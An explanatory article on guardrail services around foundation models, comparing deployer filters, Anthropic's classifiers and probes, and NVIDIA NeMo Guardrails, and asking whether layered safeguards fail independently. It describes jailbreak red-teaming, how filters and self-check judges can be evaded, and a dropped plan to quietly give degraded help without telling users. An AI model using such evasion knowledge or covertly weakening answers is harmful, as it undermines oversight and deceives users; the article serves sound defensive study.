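# Guardrail services run by deployers and vendors as independent enforcement around foundation models

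## What a guard layer is and what would make it independent

A guard layer is software outside a large language model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block or change them. Many companies that offer a chatbot rent or download a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products, instead of training their own. They are then responsible to their own customers for what the chatbot writes. Some of these companies write their own filters, and others use a product such as NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Azure AI Content Safety.

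The companies that train foundation models also run filters around them, so a harmful request may face two sets of checks, one from the model's developer and one from the business that deploys it. Whether the second set is an independent safeguard depends on what "independent" means. It can be outside the developer's control and still fail on the same requests as the developer's own checks.

### One request through a bank's chatbot

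Suppose a retail bank puts a chatbot on its website that runs on another company's language model. A customer writes that a shop charged her card twice, pastes in the full card number, and also asks whether she should move her savings into shares.

The bank's application first sends her message to the guard layer, which compares it with a policy, the written rules or categories that define what the guard must stop. The bank's policy covers threats, self-harm, attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, personal data and investment advice. The card number matches the rule on personal data, so the guard masks it by replacing the digits with a placeholder, and the rest of the message goes on to the model. If she had pasted in a command to ignore the bank's rules and list other people's accounts, the guard could have blocked the whole message. She would then have received a stock refusal,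 and the model would not have run.

The application also sends the model's reply to the guard, since a harmless question can get a bad answer. An explanation of how to dispute a charge passes. A recommendation to buy a particular fund breaks the rule on investment advice, so the customer gets the standard refusal instead. The guard can also log each verdict for the bank's staff. For some categories, the bank may want the guard to log verdicts without blocking anything, for instance while it learns how often a new rule is triggered.

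The sample code in the Amazon Web Services post *Implementing safety guardrails for applications using Amazon SageMaker* checks the input, calls the model, and then checks the output. Whenever the guard intervenes, the code logs the event and returns a preset reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, adds two stronger responses that a company can build in, which are flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down.

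A chatbot that can freeze a card or move money needs a further check on the model's proposed actions ("tool calls") before they reach the bank's systems, because a transfer may be impossible to recover, while bad text can still be withdrawn or corrected. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules match patterns in the text of the action, then one or more language models judge it, and sometimes a human reviews it. Guards for ordinary text use the same kinds of components. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model trained to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe and to name the category it violates.

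All of these make two kinds of error. A miss is a case that the guard should have stopped but did not, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it stopped. Better engineering reduces both, but for some policies it cannot eliminate both. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A ban on sixteen-digit numbers meets that condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's files does not, because no algorithm can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. For policies of the second kind, a guard with no misses has to block infinitely many harmless outputs. The proof does not predict how often a bank's filter will err in practice, but it does make a vendor's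 general promise of perfection worthless, so the remaining errors and who is responsible for them matter more than the promise.

### Who does what

These arrangements usually involve four roles. The developer is the organisation that trained the foundation model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into a product or service, here the bank. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its deployers "operators". A platform is a cloud company that hosts models, often from several developers, and sells access to them. A guard vendor supplies the filter.

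A single company can fill several of these roles. Meta develops the Llama models and publishes Llama Guard. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Meta also runs LlamaFirewall, its set of guards for AI agents, in production in its own services, which makes it a developer, guard vendor and deployer. Google develops its own models and also hosts Claude, a model from its rival Anthropic, on its Vertex AI platform. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Google runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Claude there, separately from Anthropic's filtering.

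The EU's AI Act recognises part of this division. The provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system that uses it can be different actors, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*, and both can have obligations under the Act.

### Training, filters and defence in depth

A model can also refuse requests without a filter. AWS gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which declines to explain how to hack into another person's computer. This refusal comes from training, in which developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is likely to refuse such requests.

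A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it is copied with them, and anyone who can retrain them can weaken it. An outside filter does not depend on the weights, so, as Ansari points out, controls outside the model can persist after someone has fine-tuned away the model's own safeguards. The retrained model may also have learned to write things the filter misses, however. A filter also protects only the applications that call it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) gets it without the filter. When the bank uses another company's closed model, it cannot retrain the model to its liking, but it can put a filter in front of it this week.

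Safety engineers call the use of several protections together defence in depth. They usually picture it as the psychologist James Reason's stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a condition in which it fails, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten give enormous protection if they fail independently, but no more than a single safeguard if they all fail in the same conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and people have added layers much faster than they have checked whether those layers fail independently.

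### Two senses of independence

According to the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude need not act as the last line of defence against misuse because it can count on Anthropic and operators to have "independent safeguards" in place. This phrase has two possible meanings.

An enforcer is institutionally independent when it has its own policy, budget and power to act, and the party it checks cannot overrule it. Two safeguards are statistically independent when a miss by one does not change the probability that the other misses the same case.

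Two guards can make separate errors even when one person has authority over both. If the bank's security team writes a list of forbidden text patterns and also sets up a language model as a judge, and one manager owns both and can turn both off, there is only one enforcer. Yet when Yang ran such a pair on 560 actions that human labels marked for blocking, only 7 got past both, close to the number expected by chance given their separate miss rates.

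Suppose the bank hires an outside firm with its own policy and a contract that forbids the bank to overrule its blocks. The firm has separate authority, but its filter is a language-model judge, and so is the bank's. Yang tested four such judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the stricter count of misses, errors overlapped significantly in all six pairings, including those between a Claude model and the OpenAI model. Some of that overlap may only reflect cases that are hard for any judge, and Yang's data cannot show how much. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the filters. Either way, hiring a second company does not guarantee the bank a filter that makes different errors.

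Institutional independence also depends on who owns the guard, because a guard is a check on the other party but only a weak check on its owner. A bank that runs its own guard can block an answer without the developer's permission, but it can also loosen the guard whenever customers complain. With an in-house classifier, a guard layer that the developer builds and runs around its own model, the developer can switch it off but the bank cannot.

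### The case for an outsider and the case for the developer

The argument for a separate enforcer starts from incentives. A developer sells its model's answers, and refusals lose it business. Anthropic is open about this in Claude's constitution, where it calls the risk of too much caution just as real as the risk of harm. That view is defensible, but it gives a company a reason to judge borderline cases leniently. The developer also controls much of the evidence. Ansari observes that the integrity of current capability-evaluation reports depends on the developer's own reporting. A separate institution loses nothing by concluding that another company's model has failed.

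A deployer may also know its own business better than the model's developer does, and so write rules that no developer would write for everyone. For example, Anthropic's constitution describes an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, because a passenger might take the answer as advice about flight delays.

This argument overlooks that a company with no stake in the model can still have other interests that compromise its independence. The bank wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and the guard vendor wants the bank to renew its contract. Sometimes the vendor also sells the model it guards.

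*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the opposing argument. It argues that an outside filter is the best anyone can do with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, but that the filter has no access to the internal activity where an attack takes hold, and that the attack has already succeeded by the time the filter checks the reply. This slightly overstates the case, because an output check can still keep the reply from reaching the customer after the attack has succeeded against the model, but the filter does lack information about the model's internal activity.

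Developers also see patterns of misuse across the many companies that use their models. If someone tries the same trick on fifty companies, the developer can recognize a campaign where each company sees only one odd customer. Anthropic claims to have this view across many interactions. Few banks could staff an equivalent of its in-house safeguards team, which *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as combining policy, enforcement, threat intelligence and engineering.

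*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, to a mismatch in effort, because a filter must decide quickly and with little compute while the model can reason at length. This is a problem for every such filter, including a developer's own, so it is a reason to put more resources into checking, whoever does it. Developers are also not the only ones who can see inside a model. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can inspect the same internal activity, if it has the skill.

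### Six questions for judging a case

One argument concerns motive and the other concerns knowledge, so they do not directly contradict each other. Six narrower questions help compare actual arrangements, though few arrangements have informative answers to all six.

1. Who writes the policy? Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its own servers. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm and keeps certain other filters fixed. A bank that moves a threshold has chosen how strictly to apply a category, but the vendor still decided what the category means.

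2. What did the guard's makers build it from? The answer is the guard's lineage: its base model, training data and labels. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) locates the limits of filters such as Llama Guard in their fixed category lists and finite labelled data, with likely gaps in subtle harms and in other languages. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, and Polish is not among them. Two companies that build on the same lineage may inherit the same gaps.

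3. What information reaches it? A guard may receive one message or a whole conversation, the text alone or the model's intermediate reasoning as well. Developers settle part of this for everyone else. In Ansari's comparison, Anthropic can return Claude's raw reasoning to a caller, while OpenAI releases only summaries.

4. Who can switch it off? In AWS's sample code the guard runs because the application calls it, once before the model and once after. An engineer who deletes those two calls has removed it. Ansari rated twenty technical controls on the use of AI models, filters among them, against deployers as well as users, and found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A bank is a milder worry, but it too has an off switch, and a deadline is reason enough to use it.

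5. Who pays, and who bears the loss? A deployer that pays for each check also hears at once from customers whom the guard blocked by mistake. The cost of a miss may fall later, and on somebody else. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms, which settles something between two companies and does little for a customer who has already acted on bad advice.

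6. Does it miss what the other safeguards miss? A guard's score on its own is a poor guide. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to a rule-based filter and cut its miss rate by a fifth. None of the extra catches was a case that a panel of three language-model judges had let through.

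## A developer's own classifiers: Anthropic around Claude

Anthropic writes the usage policy for Claude, trains the model, sells access to it and runs filters around it. It has published two papers on those filters and a series of system cards, which are reports on tests and safeguards that a developer releases with a model. This arrangement is the standard of comparison for outside guards because Anthropic has more information about Claude than an outsider gets, and almost no separation between enforcement and its other roles.

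### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers. Their purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so a single answer is of little use.

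The work starts with a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the allowed side includes high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed side essential for keeping the classifiers from refusing too much.

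The researchers then take a model that has not been trained to refuse and prompt it to write questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. They create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add machine-generated attacks and a pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

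Two classifiers, both language models, learn from this data. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply as Claude writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Late in training, the score at each token is the highest so far, so it never falls. This matches actual use, where the system cannot retract a decision to stop.

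### What the 2025 paper measured

The paper's two main results come from different systems. For the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a rate too high for most companies to sell such a product.

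The second system was practical for a company to run. It used smaller classifiers, had a longer list of allowed topics, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on machine-assembled jailbreak attempts, including some kinds that were absent from the classifiers' training data. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its trained refusals, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With the classifiers added, fewer than 5% did. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

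These are good numbers, but the red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype rather than this version. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the red-teamers had not attacked it either.

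The paper also measures each safeguard's effect on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Safety training lowered the success rate only slightly, from about 16% to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low partly because many attackers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them.

The increase in refusals was partly a choice. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of half a percentage point on one public collection of chats, and then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A different company or a regulator could have run the same search with other limits and got a stricter or looser filter from the same classifiers.

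### The 2026 successor

A reply can look harmless when read without its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but used about 50% more compute than the two filters, so they looked for a lighter first check that would let most conversations skip the exchange classifier.

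They settled on a linear probe. As a language model processes each token it computes a large set of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations to reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

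Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful reply often has a harmless opening, so ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that opening as harmful. The researchers instead average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and give most weight to the places where the scores indicate harm most strongly.

In the production version, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much compute as the older design.

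Cunningham and colleagues compare the new architecture's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. This overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when they rebuilt it for comparison. The new architecture reduces compute much more, and more clearly, than it reduces refusals.

Testers have found a way past every version, but the production system held up best. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

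The probe and the separate classifier also agreed less in their scores for attacks than two separate classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data. So a developer can get some statistical independence between its safeguards without involving anyone else.

### What Anthropic runs now

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict filters on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both, dated September 1, describes the cyber safeguards, which follow the design in the 2026 paper. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic, and its verdict and that of a separate language model then together determine whether to block.

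On most interfaces, when the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, so the user does not get a refusal. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so on those tasks Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older model. Under the classifiers' policy, Fable 5.1 may look for security holes in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work on compiled programs. Anthropic accepts that this also blocks some honest researchers.

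Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model also has Fable's biological safeguards. Fable 5.2, the newest release, came out on November 9 and keeps the same division, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing (trial break-ins), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 handles the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 handles the biology ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2 on their clouds, so a bank that uses Claude through Microsoft can be subject to Anthropic's classifiers.

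The bank would rarely encounter Anthropic's classifiers. *Behold Mythos!* lists the topics that Fable 5's classifiers flagged when it launched in June: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The list doesn't include investment advice or card numbers, so the bank needs its own rules for those.

### What a developer knows that a caller does not

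The probe is the clearest example of what a developer can do with access to its model's activations, which an outside guard usually lacks. It performed better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers in the 2026 paper and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either. The best results came from combining a probe with a classifier. Google has worked on the same technique for its own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that used a probe as a first line of defence before a language-model classifier that needs more compute. A company that calls Claude, Gemini or one of OpenAI's closed models over the internet receives text but no activations, so it cannot build such a probe.

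A developer also has the model's full reasoning, which the model produces before its answer, and can check it when deciding what to release. An outside guard that receives only the answer or the proposed action has to judge it without that reasoning.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep that reasoning secret. Anthropic believes that other companies distil Claude on an industrial scale, and that the copies can have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In November it extended a feature called preserved thinking to every account on its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude. Help Net Security explains that this stops distillers from editing Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning. The feature need not interfere with an honest guardrail service, but the interests of developers and guardrail services conflict, because a developer that hides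 information from distillers may also hide it from the services that check its model.

The third advantage is that Anthropic can monitor across requests and accounts, while a bank can run the same kind of monitoring only on its own customers. The safeguards on the 5.2 models look for patterns of misuse over many requests, which a filter that handles one message at a time would miss. This requires keeping data, so most customers must let Anthropic retain their traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some eligible ones can still use the models with no retention. Anthropic is also testing a version with Bridgewater, Salesforce, Stripe and others that runs the monitoring on records stored in the customer's own systems.

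### Who decides what a flag means

Anthropic decides what content is forbidden, how confident a classifier must be to flag it, and what happens after a flag. It also earns money from the answers that aren't blocked. It changed its filters repeatedly in 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the June launch, described the safeguards as conservatively tuned. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cyber requests for the September models because the models' abilities had grown. In early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks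 than with 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

Anthropic says that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. That may well be true, since a better classifier produces fewer false alarms without missing more. But the number of blocks also falls when a company loosens its filter, so a customer cannot tell from this number alone which of the two happened. Finding out requires measuring the misses as well, and Anthropic does most of that testing itself. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI institutes for attacking versions of their system, and Anthropic says that external evaluators contribute to the launch decisions it makes.

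The same problem affects the thresholds Anthropic uses to judge how dangerous a model is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the company that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its second threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have crossed it. If nobody specifies that result beforehand, an outsider can hardly show that the company got it wrong.

Anthropic had planned to treat some flagged requests about building frontier AI models differently from other flagged requests. Instead of passing them to another model, Fable 5 would give less effective help, through altered prompts or adjustments to its internal activity, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the plan and reports that Anthropic dropped it within 48 hours, after a massive negative reaction. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, dated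 June 11, states that an earlier version of the card described the initial form of these safeguards.

Public criticism achieved here what no formal checker had the power to do, but only because Anthropic had published the plan. A caller would have had little chance of noticing a quietly weakened answer, and a guard run by the caller's own company would have had no flag to log.

### Flagged, and then what?

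A classifier only produces a score. Stopping the reply, passing the request to a weaker model, suspending the account and alerting a person are all separate steps, and each can fail or be missing. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report seemed to show a complete bypass of the classifiers. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterwards. Anthropic could fix that bug with better code, but it is harder to fix a case where the software works and the company has not decided that anyone should act.

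The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* make a claim of this second kind against another developer. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged messages in his conversations and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI disputes that it is to blame for his death.

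Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death and argues that Adam's own misuse of it contributed. The company points out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. Thubron reports no later step in the case, and there is no sign since then of a ruling on the flagged messages.

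In Thubron's account, OpenAI's defence is about Adam's conduct and history and does not mention the flags. The flags matter for the argument from the terms of service because, if the parents are right, OpenAI had a rule against such conversations and a system that detected breaches, but no reliable way to get help to the user after a detection. After the suit, OpenAI itself decided to bar ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 and, a month later, to relax some of its restrictions on mental-health topics.

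The courts will have more chances to consider the question. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they accuse the company of failing to intervene although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users. This is a weaker claim than the one in *Raine*, because a company can have the means to flag a conversation without having flagged it. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe these suits as coordinated and as covering a variety of alleged illegal activities.

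Even if the allegation in *Raine* is true, an outside guard might not have done better. A bank can set its guard to log messages without blocking them, and then never read the log. Flags are also sometimes false alarms, and a company that calls a teenager's parents or the police over a misread message can do harm. But when a bank runs a second filter, at least two organisations have a chance to notice a problem. OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to users, with no deployer in between, so if its systems did flag those messages, nobody outside the company was in a position to ask what it had done about them.

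## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: a toolkit the deployer runs

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for putting checks around a language model. A bank, for example, can install the code on its own machines, write the rules and decide what happens when a message breaks one. The bank enforces those rules itself, and NVIDIA only supplies the software.

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) introduced the toolkit in *NeMo Guardrails*. They call any specific way of controlling a chatbot's output a "rail", and they distinguish the rails that a developer trains into a model from "programmable" rails that a deployer adds while the model is running. The toolkit acts as a proxy between the bank's application and the model. The application sends each message to the toolkit, which may or may not then call the model.

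### Five kinds of rail

The types differ in when they run. An input rail checks or changes the customer's message before the model receives it, for example by masking a card number. A dialog rail steers the conversation and can give a fixed reply to a certain kind of question. A retrieval rail checks passages that the application has fetched from the bank's documents to help the model answer, and can remove a name or an account number from them. An execution rail runs code the bank's engineers wrote, such as a lookup in a fraud database. An output rail checks the reply before the customer receives it.

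Recent releases also have tool rails for chatbots that can take actions. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* describes these as local structural checks that don't call a model. They can establish that a proposed transfer has an amount and an account number in the right format, but not that the customer wanted to send the money. The bank has to write its own code to check that.

### A rule against investment advice

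Deployers write dialog rules in Colang, a language that NVIDIA designed as a mix of English and Python. To stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, the bank needs three short definitions:

1. A kind of customer message, which the engineer names `ask for investment advice`, with a few examples: "Should I move my savings into shares?", "Which fund should I buy?", "Is gold safe at the moment?"
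2. A kind of reply, `decline investment advice`, with the exact words the bank wants to use.
3. A flow, which tells the toolkit to follow the first with the second.

NVIDIA calls these names canonical forms. They are short plain-language labels for what a message means.

Now a customer writes, "My savings account pays next to nothing, would you go for an index tracker?" The message doesn't match any stored example word for word. The toolkit converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches a database for the examples whose numbers are closest. It puts these examples (five, in the 2023 paper's sample prompt) and the conversation so far into a prompt that instructs the language model to write the canonical form of the new message. If the model writes `ask for investment advice`, the flow applies and the customer gets the bank's prepared reply. If no flow fits, the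 model generates the next step, using similar flows as examples, and then writes the reply.

Once the flow applies, the bank fully controls the answer. Whether it applies is less certain, because that depends on the search and on the model's label. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), an outside review of such tools, ties the toolkit's effectiveness closely to the nearest-neighbour search. The label matters more for independence, because the model that writes it is normally the same one that the rule is meant to restrain. A customer who disguises the question as a scene for a novel might therefore get a different label and never trigger the rule. The bank can set the toolkit to accept the closest stored example without calling the model, but then whether the flow applies depends entirely on the search.

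### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 kinds of request. With all the available examples in the database, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote exactly the right label for 77% of messages. With one example per kind, its accuracy fell to 50%. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored only 38% because it tended to reword the labels, but this rose to 73% when the toolkit accepted a label that was close enough. Some of these errors would have been harmless, since two kinds of request can lead to the same next step. The models are old and the percentages are out of date, but the advice to supply at least three examples of each kind of message is still sensible.

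The researchers also tested moderation on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The moderation rails send each message, and then each reply, to a language model with a yes-or-no question about harm. Each tested model appears to have done its own checking.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
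| text-davinci-003, input and output rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output rails | about 99% | 2% |

The prompts came from public collections and were not written to get past these particular rails. With a hundred prompts on each side, the difference between 97% and 99% is two prompts. Rebedea and colleagues advised deployers to avoid using the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety, and to combine it with the model's own training.

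### Two engines

The toolkit has changed a good deal since then. The library, now at version 0.24.1, has 33 built-in rails. Some call a model or a pattern-matcher on the bank's own machines, while others send text to an outside vendor such as Cisco, CrowdStrike or F5. The built-in rails also include Meta's Llama Guard, so a bank can use NVIDIA's code to run another company's safety classifier.

According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the library now has two engines, which are alternative programs for running the same configuration. LLMRails runs all five types of rail and everything written in Colang. IORails, which NVIDIA introduced as an optional extra in version 0.21.0 according to its *Release Notes*, is designed for speed. It calls each check directly instead of using Colang, so it can run input, output and tool rails but not dialog, retrieval or execution rails. The library's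 recommended entry point uses IORails when the configuration allows it and LLMRails otherwise, but the server that comes with the library still uses LLMRails unless the deployer changes a setting.

The bank's investment rule is a dialog rail, and that alone puts the whole configuration on the slower engine. The bank could instead write the ban as an instruction to a topic-checking model that screens the input, since IORails can run such a model. It would then have a plain refusal in place of the flow.

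IORails can also start the model before the input check finishes and discard the reply if the check fails, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. Customers whose messages pass the check wait less, but a message that the bank's guard blocks has already gone to the model, and has left the bank if the model runs on another company's servers. A rail that masks card numbers would be useless if the model had already received them, so IORails turns the feature off when any input rail rewrites the text.

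In both engines, output rails check the model's final answer but not its reasoning, a gap that a deployer could easily overlook. In its simplest mode, IORails returns the reasoning at the start of the same message as the answer, so an application that displays the whole message would show customers text that no output rail had checked.

### When the model is its own judge

The simplest checks in the library, called "self-check" rails, need no guard model. A self-check rail inserts the customer's message or the chatbot's reply into a question the deployer has written, and a language model answers yes to block it or no to allow it. One of NVIDIA's sample questions lists content to block, including requests to impersonate someone, abusive language and any message containing code.

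The configuration determines which model answers the self-check. In the open-source library, the bank can name a separate model. If it names none, the main model, which runs the chatbot, answers, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*. In NeMo Platform, a larger NVIDIA product that includes guardrails, the main model in each request performs the self-check, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Terminology*.

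A bank whose chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can end up using the same model to judge the chatbot. The bank still controls the policy, since it wrote the question the judge answers and can rewrite it without asking OpenAI. But OpenAI's training determines how the model interprets that question, including what counts as "abusive" or as "investment advice". If OpenAI changes the model, both the chatbot and its judge change.

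A vague question also leaves part of the policy to the model's interpretation. In NVIDIA's shorter sample, the question is whether a message would make a model "deviate from good aligned responses". NVIDIA acknowledges that this relies on the model's understanding of the phrase, and presents all its sample questions only as starting points. A bank that used this question in production would be enforcing the developer's idea of good behaviour as its own policy.

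Self-checks still help. In the 2023 test, text-davinci-003 let through far fewer harmful prompts when a model first judged whether each one was harmful. If that model was also text-davinci-003, as seems likely, it could recognise many harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered. The gain was far smaller for gpt-3.5-turbo, which already refused most of them. A self-check can't be expected to stop a request that the model fails to recognise as harmful both when judging and when answering. An attacker can also target both steps with one message, because the judge's prompt includes the customer's message.

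Naming a second model for the checks helps, but how much depends on the model. NVIDIA's sample configuration uses GPT-5.5 for the chatbot and GPT-4.1-mini, a different model from the same developer, for the checks. For production, NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* recommends a dedicated safety model over self-checks.

The same guide also warns about the length limit on self-check answers. NeMo Platform sets it to three tokens by default, which is enough for "yes" or "no". A model that reasons before it answers can use up those tokens without reaching either word, and the toolkit then blocks the message. If a bank upgraded its chatbot to a reasoning model without raising the limit, the chatbot could start refusing harmless questions.

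### What NVIDIA's own guards came from

NVIDIA supplies dedicated safety models for these checks, which it made by fine-tuning other companies' models. To make Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, formerly sold under the NemoGuard name, NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 30,000 prompts and responses that its own annotators had labelled. An average of twelve annotators, all living in the United States, did the labelling over six months.

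The next version, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), used the same Llama base but drew its training data from more varied sources. NVIDIA translated its English examples into other languages and added synthetic ones. Two Mixtral models from the French company Mistral generated the synthetic examples, and Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled them.

NVIDIA then moved to a Google base model. NVIDIA's model card *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes a guard first released in November 2025. NVIDIA made it by training Google's Gemma-3-4B-it on short explanations, extracted from Qwen3-32B, of why each example deserved its label. Nemotron 3 Content Safety has the same Google base, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety*. So does the newest guard in the family, which NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) dates to June. Human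 annotators labelled much of the newest guard's training data. Larger Qwen models wrote its reasoning examples, and models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral labelled some of the synthetic data.

Meta, Google and Alibaba still have no say over individual blocking decisions, because the bank has its own copy of the guard's weights. But the bank has to accept Google's terms of use for Gemma, which come with the guard, so institutional independence from the base model's developer is high but not complete.

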